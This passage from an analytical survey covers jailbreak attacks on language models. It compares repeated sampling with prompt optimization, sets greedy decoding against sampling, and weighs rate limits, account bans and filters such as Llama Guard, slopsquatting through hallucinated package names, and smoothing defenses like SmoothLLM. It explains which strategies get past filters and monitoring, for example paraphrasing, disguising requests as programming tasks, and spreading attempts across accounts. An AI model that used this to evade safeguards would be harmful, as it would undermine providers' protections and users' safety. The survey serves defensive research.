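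*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts, and fits to up to 100 varied prompts per request predicted the results at 10,000. If this is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will overstate how many requests still fail after very many attempts. In both models, the average success rate rises more slowly than the rate for a single prompt. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) likewise reports that most of the increase comes between a few samples and a moderate number.

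### Dividing effort between a better prompt and more answers

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Beyer and colleagues measured whether an attacker gains more from improving a prompt or from sampling more answers to it. They used five published attacks that normally put nearly all their effort into improving the prompt. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a suffix that makes a compliant opening more likely, and REINFORCE-GCG adds feedback from a judge. BEAST builds a suffix with a form of beam search. AutoDAN evolves natural-looking prompts, and PAIR rewrites the request.

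The targets were four open models, tested on the first 100 HarmBench requests. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B had ordinary safety training. The third was a Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defense that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts producing harmful text. The fourth was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, which its developers had trained to go back to refusing even when its response began by complying.

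The researchers ran each attack once, saved the prompt from each step and sampled many answers to each prompt at T = 0.7. This let them compare ways of dividing a budget without rerunning the attacks. The cost column in the table compares one step of prompt improvement with one more 256-token answer. The other columns give the attack success rate with 1 answer and with 50.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in answers | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
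|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 322 | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| BEAST | 45 | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| GCG | 92 | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |
| PAIR | 35 | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |

Sampling fifty more answers takes less compute than a single GCG step, and the attack ran for up to 250 steps. When Beyer and colleagues held total compute equal, sampling more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. An attacker could also cause as much harm as the original attack with as little as a hundredth of the compute. Matching the original attacks took the least compute at 100 to 200 answers per request. For higher levels of harm, the best number was close to 500, the most they tried.

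An attacker gains from repeated attempts rather than from sampling itself. Averaged over all the experiments, attacks with a single attempt succeeded 16.4% of the time under greedy decoding and 14.1% under sampling, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The table also shows that q varies widely between requests. If every request had the same 3% chance under GCG on the model with circuit breakers, 50 tries would have broken 78% of them. The actual figure was 12%, so the defense left most requests with a very small q and a few with a much larger one. On the deeply aligned model, GCG's success rate rose from 6% with one try to 37% with 50. Testing only one answer per request would have shown only a small difference between the two defenses.

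Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B when GCG gets one answer per request (the attack succeeds 25% of the time against 32%), but less safe when it gets 50 (73% against 65%). Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma being more prone to rare but severe failures. The test used only 100 requests, so gaps of seven or eight points could partly be chance. The REINFORCE-GCG results give their explanation some support, since the two models tie with one answer and Gemma is 16 points worse with 50.

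The researchers hand-labeled 400 answers that the judge had marked harmful, to check whether sampling 50 answers had simply given it more chances to err. The judge was right about 59% of those from greedy decoding and 54% of those from the sampled runs most prone to misjudgment, where only one answer had been marked harmful. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma from 25% to 20% with one answer and from 73% to 70% with 50. The rate with 50 answers fell less because a successful request usually had several harmful answers among them.

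Improving the prompt often helped little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced prompts that worked better than the ones they started with. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals, without making the compliant answers more harmful. Beyer and colleagues then changed GCG's goal from producing a compliant opening to making the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. On Gemma, this version succeeded on 6% of requests with one answer per request and 79% with 50. An attack that looks almost harmless under greedy decoding can therefore be very effective under sampling.

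The experiments covered only four models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters and from the Gemma and Llama families. They did not use top-p or similar sampling cut-offs, which might have removed some of the rare harmful answers. They also fixed the sampling schedule in advance, whereas a real attacker could adjust it during the attack. GCG and REINFORCE-GCG need access to the model's internals, which someone attacking a hosted service does not have. PAIR needs only the model's answers, so its results are more relevant to that attacker.

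### Changing the prompt instead of repeating it

The main objection to using greedy decoding as a defense against repeated requests is that an attacker can reword the prompt slightly each time. Each new wording slightly changes the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens, and one wording may put compliance ahead of refusal. Rewording the prompt thus brings back the variation in answers that greedy decoding removes.

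*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* tested this in 2024 on 17 models with 450 harmful requests, assuming an attacker who had no skill and received no feedback. For each request, the attacker made 25 copies with small random changes, such as replacing about 5% of the characters, and got one greedy answer to each. On the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, this raised the success rate by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points over a single greedy answer to the original request. Changing characters throughout the request generally worked better than adding a random string in one place. Judge errors probably don't explain all of the gain, because the researchers used human labels to set how many of the 25 answers had to be harmful before a request counted as broken.

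Hughes and colleagues extended this idea the same year with their best-of-N attack, which tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request at T = 1. It succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% for a single unaltered request to Claude. Most attackers would not need 10,000 versions, since 100 versions succeeded on 41% of requests for Claude and 50% for GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

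Repeating the whole attack at temperature 0 lowered the success rate on every text model, by between 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Greedy decoding therefore stopped an attacker who repeated the same request but did much less against one who altered it.

Studies disagree on how much altering the request helps when the model already samples. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* found that random edits on top of sampling tended to lower the success rate, although deleting characters raised it for some models. Hughes and colleagues found that after 500 tries at T = 1, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on three leading models of the time. In the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, altering characters raised the number of requests that succeeded from 52 to 89 out of 100 on Llama 3.1 8B. The last two studies allowed many more tries and used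 heavier alterations, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

A strong prompt reduces the benefit of repetition, much as it reduces the effect of temperature on a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues also disguised each request as a programming task and sent each disguised request 100 times. At temperature 1, this succeeded on 95 to 98 of the 100 requests across four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. At temperature 0, it still succeeded on 74 to 86, even though the attacker got the same answer every time, apart from rounding effects.

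The hosted models in all these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The reasoning about repetition and variation does not depend on which model is attacked.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each try is independent of the others. This is accurate for fresh samples from one fixed prompt. It fails when the attacker picks a random wording and then tries it several times, because those tries share whatever is good or bad about the wording. Biroli gives a formula for an attacker who tries N random wordings M times each. For a single request, the chance of success is

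1 − [average over wordings of (1 − q)^M]^N

The next table applies it to an attacker with 100 tries. The average q over all wordings is 1% in every row, but the rows differ in how much q varies across wordings.

| How q varies between wordings | 1 wording, 100 tries | 10 wordings, 10 tries each | 100 wordings, 1 try each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording has q = 1% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| One in ten has q = 10%, the rest 0 | 10% | 49% | 63% |
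| One in a hundred has q = 100%, the rest 0 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The bottom row shows greedy decoding, where each wording either always works or never does. An attacker gains almost nothing by repeating one wording, but one who uses a new wording each time does exactly as well as under sampling, because only the average q matters when each wording is tried once.

The decoding rule can still help the defender by changing that average. Suppose 98 wordings in 100 leave refusal ahead by 4, and the other two put compliance ahead by 1. The average q is then 2% under greedy decoding and 3.2% at T = 1. After 100 new wordings, the attacker's chance of success is 87% under greedy decoding and 96% under sampling. If no wording puts compliance ahead, the attacker's chance is zero under greedy decoding but not under sampling. Greedy decoding therefore gives lasting protection against an attacker who varies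 the wording only when the model refuses a request so firmly that no small change would put compliance ahead.

Beyer and colleagues found that taking all samples from an attack's final prompt worked about as well as spreading them over the prompts it had tried along the way. Successive prompts in their experiments therefore probably had similar values of q. Attacks such as PAIR also use each failed attempt to revise the next prompt, and neither formula accounts for this.

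### What limits the number of attempts

Providers can slow attackers down with rate limits. *MCP Guardian* (2025), a security layer for servers that give AI systems access to outside tools, uses 5 requests per minute as an example. At that rate, 100 attempts take 20 minutes, and an attacker could make 7,200 in a day. With q = 0.1%, the probability that at least one of a day's attempts would succeed is 99.9%. A rate limit therefore prevents an attack only if the attacker is in a hurry or someone notices in the meantime.

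Banning accounts limits only the number of attempts per account. Suppose each attempt has a q = 1% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% risk of a ban. The attacker then has a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and a 62% chance with ten accounts. How well bans work therefore depends on how expensive or difficult it is to open new accounts. The 10% is only an illustration, because there is little public evidence on how quickly AI companies detect and ban people who do this.

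Repeated attempts can be hard to detect. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that monitoring has to cover all users' traffic, because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, and that ordinary users often send similar requests too. The decoding rule may also matter. Under sampling, an attacker can repeat the same request, which is easy to spot, while greedy decoding forces the attacker to vary it, making each attempt look more like ordinary traffic.

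Filters reduce q but don't change k. If a filter independently catches 99% of harmful answers, q falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts. In practice, a filter's mistakes are not independent. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text will either block a given prompt every time or admit it every time. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by placing Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, in front of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many of 100 requests they broke within 100 tries at T = 1.

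| What the attacker sent | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| The same request each time | 52 | 5 |
| Randomly altered characters | 89 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | 69 | 52 |
| One disguised version each time | 95 | 13 |
| Disguised paraphrases | 99 | 57 |

The filter was strong against repetition but much weaker against rewording. Random alterations helped the attacker less than paraphrases did, so the changes have to affect what the filter detects.

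Some defenses instead have the protected model judge a request before answering it. If the model samples its output, it samples that judgment too, so each repeated request gives the attacker another chance to get past it. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a defense that combines the judgment and the answer in one response, against the disguised requests. On Gemma 2 9B it stopped 99.8% of attempts, yet 12 of the 100 requests got through at least once in 100 tries. Llama Guard 3, working alone, stopped fewer attempts (95.6%) but let through only 10 requests, because its failures were concentrated on a few of them.

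Switching the protected model to greedy decoding made SAGE much more effective. On Llama 3.1 8B, the number of broken requests fell from 59 to 16, compared with a fall from 96 to 83 without a defense. On Gemma, it fell from 12 to 0. Another defense, SelfDefend, has a separate model judge the request at temperature 0, whatever settings the protected model uses. With this defense, the same switch lowered the number from 21 to 13 on Llama and from 21 to 17 on Gemma. A provider can therefore keep sampling its answers and still deny attackers repeated chances at the safety check by having a separate model do the check greedily, although attackers can still reword the request.

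## What an attacker gains when a working attack keeps working

A prompt that works once under greedy decoding should keep working, so an attacker can test it in private, share it, or save it for an occasion that allows only one try. Under sampling, one success shows only that the prompt's chance of working is above zero. This repeatability is more useful to the attacker when the test setup closely matches the real target and when the prompt would have been unreliable under sampling.

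### When a success carries over

According to Joshi and colleagues, two greedy runs give identical output only if the system does its arithmetic in a fixed order, on the same hardware and software versions, and the provider has not changed the model without notice. An attacker controls all of these conditions when running an open model, but none of them when attacking a hosted service.

Hosted services do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, even over a short period. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But rounding turns compliance into refusal only when the two are almost equally likely, so a prompt that makes compliance much more likely than refusal should keep working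 on either service.

Differences in context are a bigger obstacle. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that an AI agent will read while carrying out a task. The attacker gets one chance, when the agent reads it. The model's input also includes the developer's system prompt, the user's request and anything else the agent has read. An attacker can often test the instruction on the same agent beforehand, but rarely knows what the user will ask it to do. The test and the real attack then have different inputs, and greedy decoding guarantees the same answer only for the same input.

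Suppose the hidden instruction gives compliance a logit lead of 2 over refusal in nine out of ten users' contexts, while refusal leads by 1 in the tenth. The attack works on 90% of users under greedy decoding and 82% under sampling at T = 1, so greedy decoding helps this attacker only a little. If the agent must comply at five separate steps, with the same leads at each step, the attack still works on 90% of users under greedy decoding but on only 48% under sampling.

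### Succeeding several times in a row

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability q, the attack succeeds k times in a row with probability q^k. An attack that works 80% of the time therefore works five times in a row only about 33% of the time.

| q | 1 success | 5 in a row | 10 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% |
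| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The formula applies to a single prompt with a known q, but a published success rate of 80% may be an average over many prompts. If 80% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the share that works five times in a row is still 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues show that, as k grows, the formula's average over a set of prompts approaches the share of prompts with q = 1.

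Their paper, from May 2026, opens with an example of an attack that has a nominal success rate of 80% and a prompt that works in only 5 of 10 attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The 80% refers to a recent closed model, and the 5 in 10 refers to the open model on which the attacker developed the prompt. The figures also count different things, since a success rate is a share of requests and 5 in 10 is an estimate of q for one prompt.

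The researchers ran four attacks on five open models from Meta, Google and IBM, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The attacks were best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (which explores a tree of reworded prompts) and Crescendo (which leads up to the harmful request over several turns). Two versions of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, served as judges. A prompt counted as successful only if the judge returned k harmful verdicts in a row.

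Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from variation in the judge's verdicts and not from the attacks failing. Crescendo received ten harmful verdicts in a row 32% of the time with the judge at temperature 1, compared with 86% at temperature 0. The experiment is good evidence that sampled judges are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about how often a working prompt fails on its next use. Its precision is also unclear, because the paper gives the size of the test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

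Most attack programs keep a prompt as soon as it succeeds once. Monteuuis and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which the program kept a prompt only after it had succeeded ten times in a row, with a different seed each time. This raised the share of prompts that were later judged successful ten times in a row by 12 to 30 percentage points.

Testing each prompt repeatedly helps an attacker distinguish reliable prompts from ones that succeeded by luck. Suppose half of the attacker's candidate prompts have a success rate of q = 50% and half have q = 99%. A prompt that has succeeded once has a 66% chance of being in the reliable half, and one that has succeeded ten times in a row has a 99.9% chance. An attacker can therefore find dependable prompts under sampling too, if some exist and extra queries are easy to make. Greedy decoding reduces the test to one query, and it can also make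 a mediocre prompt dependable.

### What each attempt tells the attacker

An attacker who improves a prompt step by step needs to know whether each change helped. Under sampling, the attacker has to estimate q from a limited number of answers. Suppose the attacker accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one, which are the conventional error rates in statistics. Telling a prompt with success probability q₁ from one with q₂ then takes about

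7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

answers from each. For 10% and 15% this comes to 683, and a slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the comparison takes roughly 690 queries per prompt. Telling 10% from 50% takes only about 20 per prompt. Sampling hides small improvements from an attacker but not large ones.

This noise is mostly a problem for attackers who want a reliable prompt. An attacker comparing the 10% prompt with the 15% one would collect about 170 harmful answers in the process, and someone who needed only one harmful answer could have stopped much earlier.

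Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but it also hides an attacker's progress until the attack works. Suppose successive changes to a prompt reduce refusal's lead over compliance from 4 to 2, then to 0.5, and finally put compliance ahead by 0.5. Under greedy decoding, the attacker sees three refusals and then a success, with no sign that the first two changes helped. At T = 1, the chance of success rises from 1.8% to 11.9%, then to 37.8% and 62.2%, and the attacker could detect the first improvement by sampling about 100 answers to each of the first two versions. Once a prompt works, greedy decoding gives much more useful feedback, because a single query shows whether an altered version still works.

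Experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that noise in the target's answers does not hamper these attacks much. They varied the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 while each attack searched for a prompt. For the smaller models, this changed the later success rate by at most 14 points, in no consistent direction. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a higher temperature during the search helped the attacker slightly, by up to 18 points.

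Noise in the attacker's own judge mattered more for best-of-N, which stops at the first answer the judge calls harmful, so a mistaken verdict can end the search with a prompt that doesn't work. With the larger judge, changing the judge's temperature moved best-of-N's results by up to 30 points and those of the other three attacks by at most 8. Providers can't control this noise, because attackers choose their own judges and can run them greedily.

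### Software packages that do not exist

Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices such a name can upload malicious code under it to a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone who later gets the same recommendation and follows it will install the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker needs no jailbreak and has no contact with the victim, so the attack depends on the model recommending the same name again.

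According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the researcher Bar Lanyado ran an early test by asking several models 2,500 programming questions and looking for invented package names that recurred. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of these names and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. The count does not show how many of these downloads resulted from a model's advice.

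*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that do not exist. It used 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated by 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages named in those samples, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

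To find out whether the same names came back, they took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The original name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. It recurred more than once for 58%, which leaves only about 3% where it recurred exactly once. The probability that a prompt would produce a given invented name, which corresponds to a jailbreak's probability of success, was therefore usually close to 0 or 1. An attacker can easily pick out the names worth registering by running a prompt ten times.

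Some of this consistency may come from the decoding settings. In their main experiments, the researchers generated code at temperature 0.7 but asked for lists of packages at temperature 0.01, which is almost greedy decoding. If the repeat test used the same settings, package names might recur less often in a product that samples everything at temperature 1.

Spracklen and colleagues also varied the temperature on four models. For the OpenAI models, the share of invented names rose only slightly between T = 0 and T = 1, then rose sharply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at T = 2. At their highest temperatures, the open models produced more invented names than real ones. Narrowing the choice of tokens with top-p, top-k or a similar rule raised the rate slightly on average. The researchers conclude that greedy decoding would still produce fictitious packages, because many invented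 names consist of the model's most likely tokens.

This experiment measured how often models invented any package name, but an attacker cares how often they invent a particular one. Suppose a model gives one invented name a probability of 40%, the correct package 30%, and three other invented names 10% each. Sampling produces an invented name 70% of the time, but an attacker who has registered only the most common one reaches 40% of the people who send this prompt. With greedy decoding, the attacker would reach all of them. If the correct package had 40% and the leading invented name 30%, the attacker would reach nobody, because greedy decoding would always choose the correct package. High temperatures can therefore increase the number of errors while making each one less useful to an attacker.

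*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 on eight small open models and four programming languages. On average, 25.6% of the packages recommended under greedy decoding did not exist, compared with 29.7% under sampling. For Python, the models also recommended about 40% fewer packages under greedy decoding, so the number of invented ones fell by more than half. Under greedy decoding, the averages for Python and for Ruby each stayed the same across all three runs of the experiment, and an attacker would exploit this repeatability.

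The effect varied widely between models. Greedy decoding cut the JavaScript rate from 33.7% to 13.2% for Gemma 3 1B, but raised the Rust rate from 49.1% to 70.7% for the smallest DeepSeek model. Two other models have identical figures under both settings in all four languages. That is hard to explain if only one setting used sampling, so those results may contain an error.

Temperature may not matter when the mistake is systematic. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested four models on Rust code and found that temperature had no significant effect between T = 0 and T = 2. Nearly half of the invented names were parts of Rust's standard library that the models treated as separate packages. A model that has learned the wrong rule will probably keep applying it at any reasonable temperature. These errors are also harder to exploit, because Rust downloads a package only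 if the developer lists it in a separate project file.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the Python and JavaScript measurement in April 2026 with newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each of the five models answered about 40,000 prompts once, mostly at its default settings. Churilov checked every name against the live registries in November and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. Of the 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 came from all five models. An attacker who registered one of those 104 names could reach users of several companies' products, even though none of the models was set to decode greedily.

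Few people seem to have registered the invented names. About 1% (25 of 2,282) had an owner within roughly six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment. Spracklen had said in IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* in April 2025 that there were no confirmed attacks of this kind. The malware that Churilov found shows that the risk is real, but not that anyone installed it because a model recommended it.

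### Whether a repeatable attack is easier to fix

Defenders can use the same predictability. In April 2026, Churilov sent an earlier version of the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket, a company that checks packages for malware. PyPI reported that its existing rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Socket concluded that outsiders could not exploit 6 of the 18 JavaScript names. A registry that blocks a name protects users of every model that invents it, whatever decoding settings they use.

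Registries can find such names without a researcher's list, because their logs of failed requests show which nonexistent packages developers are trying to install. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls that the term "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation about these logs. The logs would help an attacker choose a name, but registries have access to them first.

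Defenders have to block a hallucinated package name before an attacker registers it. In the general-audience article *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues warn that a tool that only checks whether a recommended package exists will approve a malicious one as soon as someone uploads it.

Sharing a list of predictable errors could also help attackers. Churilov was able to test this because the list accidentally became public a day after the disclosure and stayed online for six months. Among comparable names, people registered none of the 87 on the list and 2 of the 101 that had never been public. The groups were small, but the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase in the registration rate of more than 2.5 percentage points. Churilov estimates that anyone could collect a similar set of names for about $1,160, so the list may have given attackers little that they could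 not easily find themselves.

Jailbreaks are harder to fix than package names because no registry can block them centrally. The provider has to change the model, its instructions or its filters. But greedy decoding makes a reported jailbreak easier to confirm, since one query is enough if the provider has the full context and the arithmetic is stable. For a prompt with q = 1%, a provider that samples needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the jailbreak succeed. A provider that has stored the seeds can instead replay the reported answer.

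Checking the repair is more difficult. Under sampling, about 300 harmless answers in a row are needed to show with 95% confidence that q is below 1%. Under greedy decoding, one refusal shows that the exact prompt no longer works, but not how much more likely refusal is than compliance. If refusal is only slightly more likely, a small change in wording may still work. In that case the repaired model would comply almost half the time at T = 1, so even a few sampled answers would probably expose the weak repair. A provider that serves greedy answers can run this check by sampling during its own tests.

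Repeatability also helps the attacker before it helps the defender, because the provider can't start a repair until it learns of the exploit. If thousands of people use a published jailbreak, the provider will probably notice soon, but a hidden instruction that an attacker tests on a private copy and uses against a few agents may never be reported. Providers can reduce this advantage by making deployments differ, so that an attack that works on one doesn't work on the next. With open models, even a fast repair has limited reach, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running the old version.

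## Random changes to the prompt and the guarantees they give

Sampling adds randomness to a model's answer. A provider can instead add randomness to the prompt, by running the model on many randomly altered copies and combining the results. This method, called smoothing, sometimes comes with a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input within a stated size can alter the combined result. If the proof is correct, an attack can succeed only by making a larger change, or one of a kind that the proof does not cover.

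### How smoothing works

Suppose a detector f returns 1 for prompts it classifies as harmful and 0 for all others. To smooth it, the provider makes a random copy z of the prompt x, for example by hiding a tenth of the tokens, and runs the detector on the copy. After many repetitions, the share of copies that the detector flags is an estimate of

g(x) = E[f(z)]

where E stands for the average over all the copies that the random process could produce, weighted by their probabilities. The system then compares g(x) with a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 amounts to a majority vote, and a lower one makes the system flag more prompts.

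A single changed word can flip f from 1 to 0, but it can't always do the same to g, because some copies hide the changed word and are therefore identical to copies of the original prompt. A certificate quantifies this overlap.

The best-known certificate comes from work on images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ to every pixel. In the case of two labels, suppose a classifier gives one of them to noisy copies of an image with probability p, where p is above one half. The majority label then stays the same for every change to the image that is smaller than

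R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the color values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16. A change of size 1 could move one color value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that would still produce the observed p. For that classifier, a change of size L lowers the probability of the majority label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 can lower it from 99% to no lower than 91%, and a change of size 1 to no lower than 63%, which is still a majority. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified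 correct labels for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5, but for only 12% against changes of size 3.

This measure of size doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed by adding a number to it. However, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that the method does not depend on normally distributed noise. For text, the noise can hide or replace tokens or characters, and the size of an attack is the number of tokens or characters that differ between two prompts.

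### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used smoothing to defend against jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM*, after noticing that the nonsensical suffixes GCG produces are fragile. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. A judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the system returns a random answer from the larger group. If most of the answers are harmful, it returns a harmful one, although a provider that trusted its judge could refuse instead.

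To calculate how well this works, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails if at least k characters of its suffix change, and succeeds otherwise. Let a be the probability that one altered copy gets a harmless answer. The probability that at least half of the N copies do is

Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies and a = 0.8, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time. A tie counts in the defender's favor.

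| Chance that one copy gets a harmless answer (a) | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 36.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.3% | 54.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps the defender when a is above one half. When a is below one half, adding more copies eventually helps the attacker.

The value of a depends on how many of the changed characters fall in the suffix. If M characters change in a prompt of m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, the probability that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

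C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

The original paper mistakenly prints the first term as C(M, i), which a 2025 revision of the theory corrects. The average prompt in the Llama 2 experiments had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of it means changing 16 characters, about 9 of them in the suffix. If the attack fails after k = 8 changes, a is 78% and a vote over 10 copies stops the attack 99.0% of the time. If it fails only after k = 12 changes, a is 9% and the vote stops it less than 0.1% of the time.

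The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on k, a property of the attack that the defender does not choose and has to estimate from known attacks. Robey and colleagues call their result a certificate, but it gives the probability of stopping a suffix already known to be fragile. It doesn't rule out a sturdier suffix of the same length.

In tests, SmoothLLM worked well against attacks that rely on a fragile suffix, such as GCG. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters replaced, GCG's success rate fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both models. PAIR rewords requests instead of adding a fragile suffix, and SmoothLLM only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

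This protection makes answers slower and worse for ordinary users. Ten copies take ten times as many model runs. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When the researchers changed 20% of the characters, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Some judges count such replies as jailbreaks, so changing more characters can raise the measured attack success rate.

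### Attacks that usually fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. They ran GCG and PAIR attacks against Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B and measured success after different numbers of changes. The success rate declined gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with randomly chosen characters replaced, it roughly followed

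success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

In the revised theory, an attack can still succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes to its suffix. The probability a that a copy gets a harmless answer is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more of the changed characters fall in the suffix. The binomial formula for the vote stays the same.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters alters six or more suffix characters in 97.8% of copies, so a is at least 93%. They recommend 10 copies, but under their formula two would stop the attack 99.5% of the time.

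This result is more realistic than the original, but it still depends on how ε varies between attacks. The fitted curve gives an average over many prompts, while the vote formula applies to one prompt at a time. If every suffix succeeds in 5% of its altered copies, a vote over 10 copies stops nearly all the suffixes. If one suffix in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but that one suffix gets through however many copies the provider uses.

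The theory also assumes that the attacker cannot see the random seeds or adjust the suffix to the particular copies. The paper fits ε to existing attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters and warns that the fit may not carry over to other models. The result is best read as a forecast for attacks similar to those it measured.

### Rewriting the copies

Random typing errors produce text unlike anything in ordinary conversation, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced them with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their system first damages some characters or words in each copy of the prompt, which is meant to break the attack. It then tries to make the text readable again, for example by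 correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or translating it.

If most of the copies get refusals, the system returns one of those refusals. Otherwise it answers the original prompt. SmoothLLM has a variant that also answers the original prompt, but it does so whenever at least one copy gets a harmless answer. Taken literally, that rule returns the jailbroken answer exactly when the random changes have defeated the attack. Robey and colleagues report that the variant protects about as well as the standard version, which is hard to reconcile with this description.

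Lin and colleagues' guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, the chance a that one copy gets a refusal must be at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

This bound holds for any smoothing method that takes a majority vote, but it is much weaker than the binomial formula. With 10 copies and a = 0.8, it guarantees that the vote stops the attack at least 83.5% of the time, while the exact figure is 99.4%. To guarantee 99% with 10 copies, the bound requires a = 0.98, while the binomial formula requires only 0.78.

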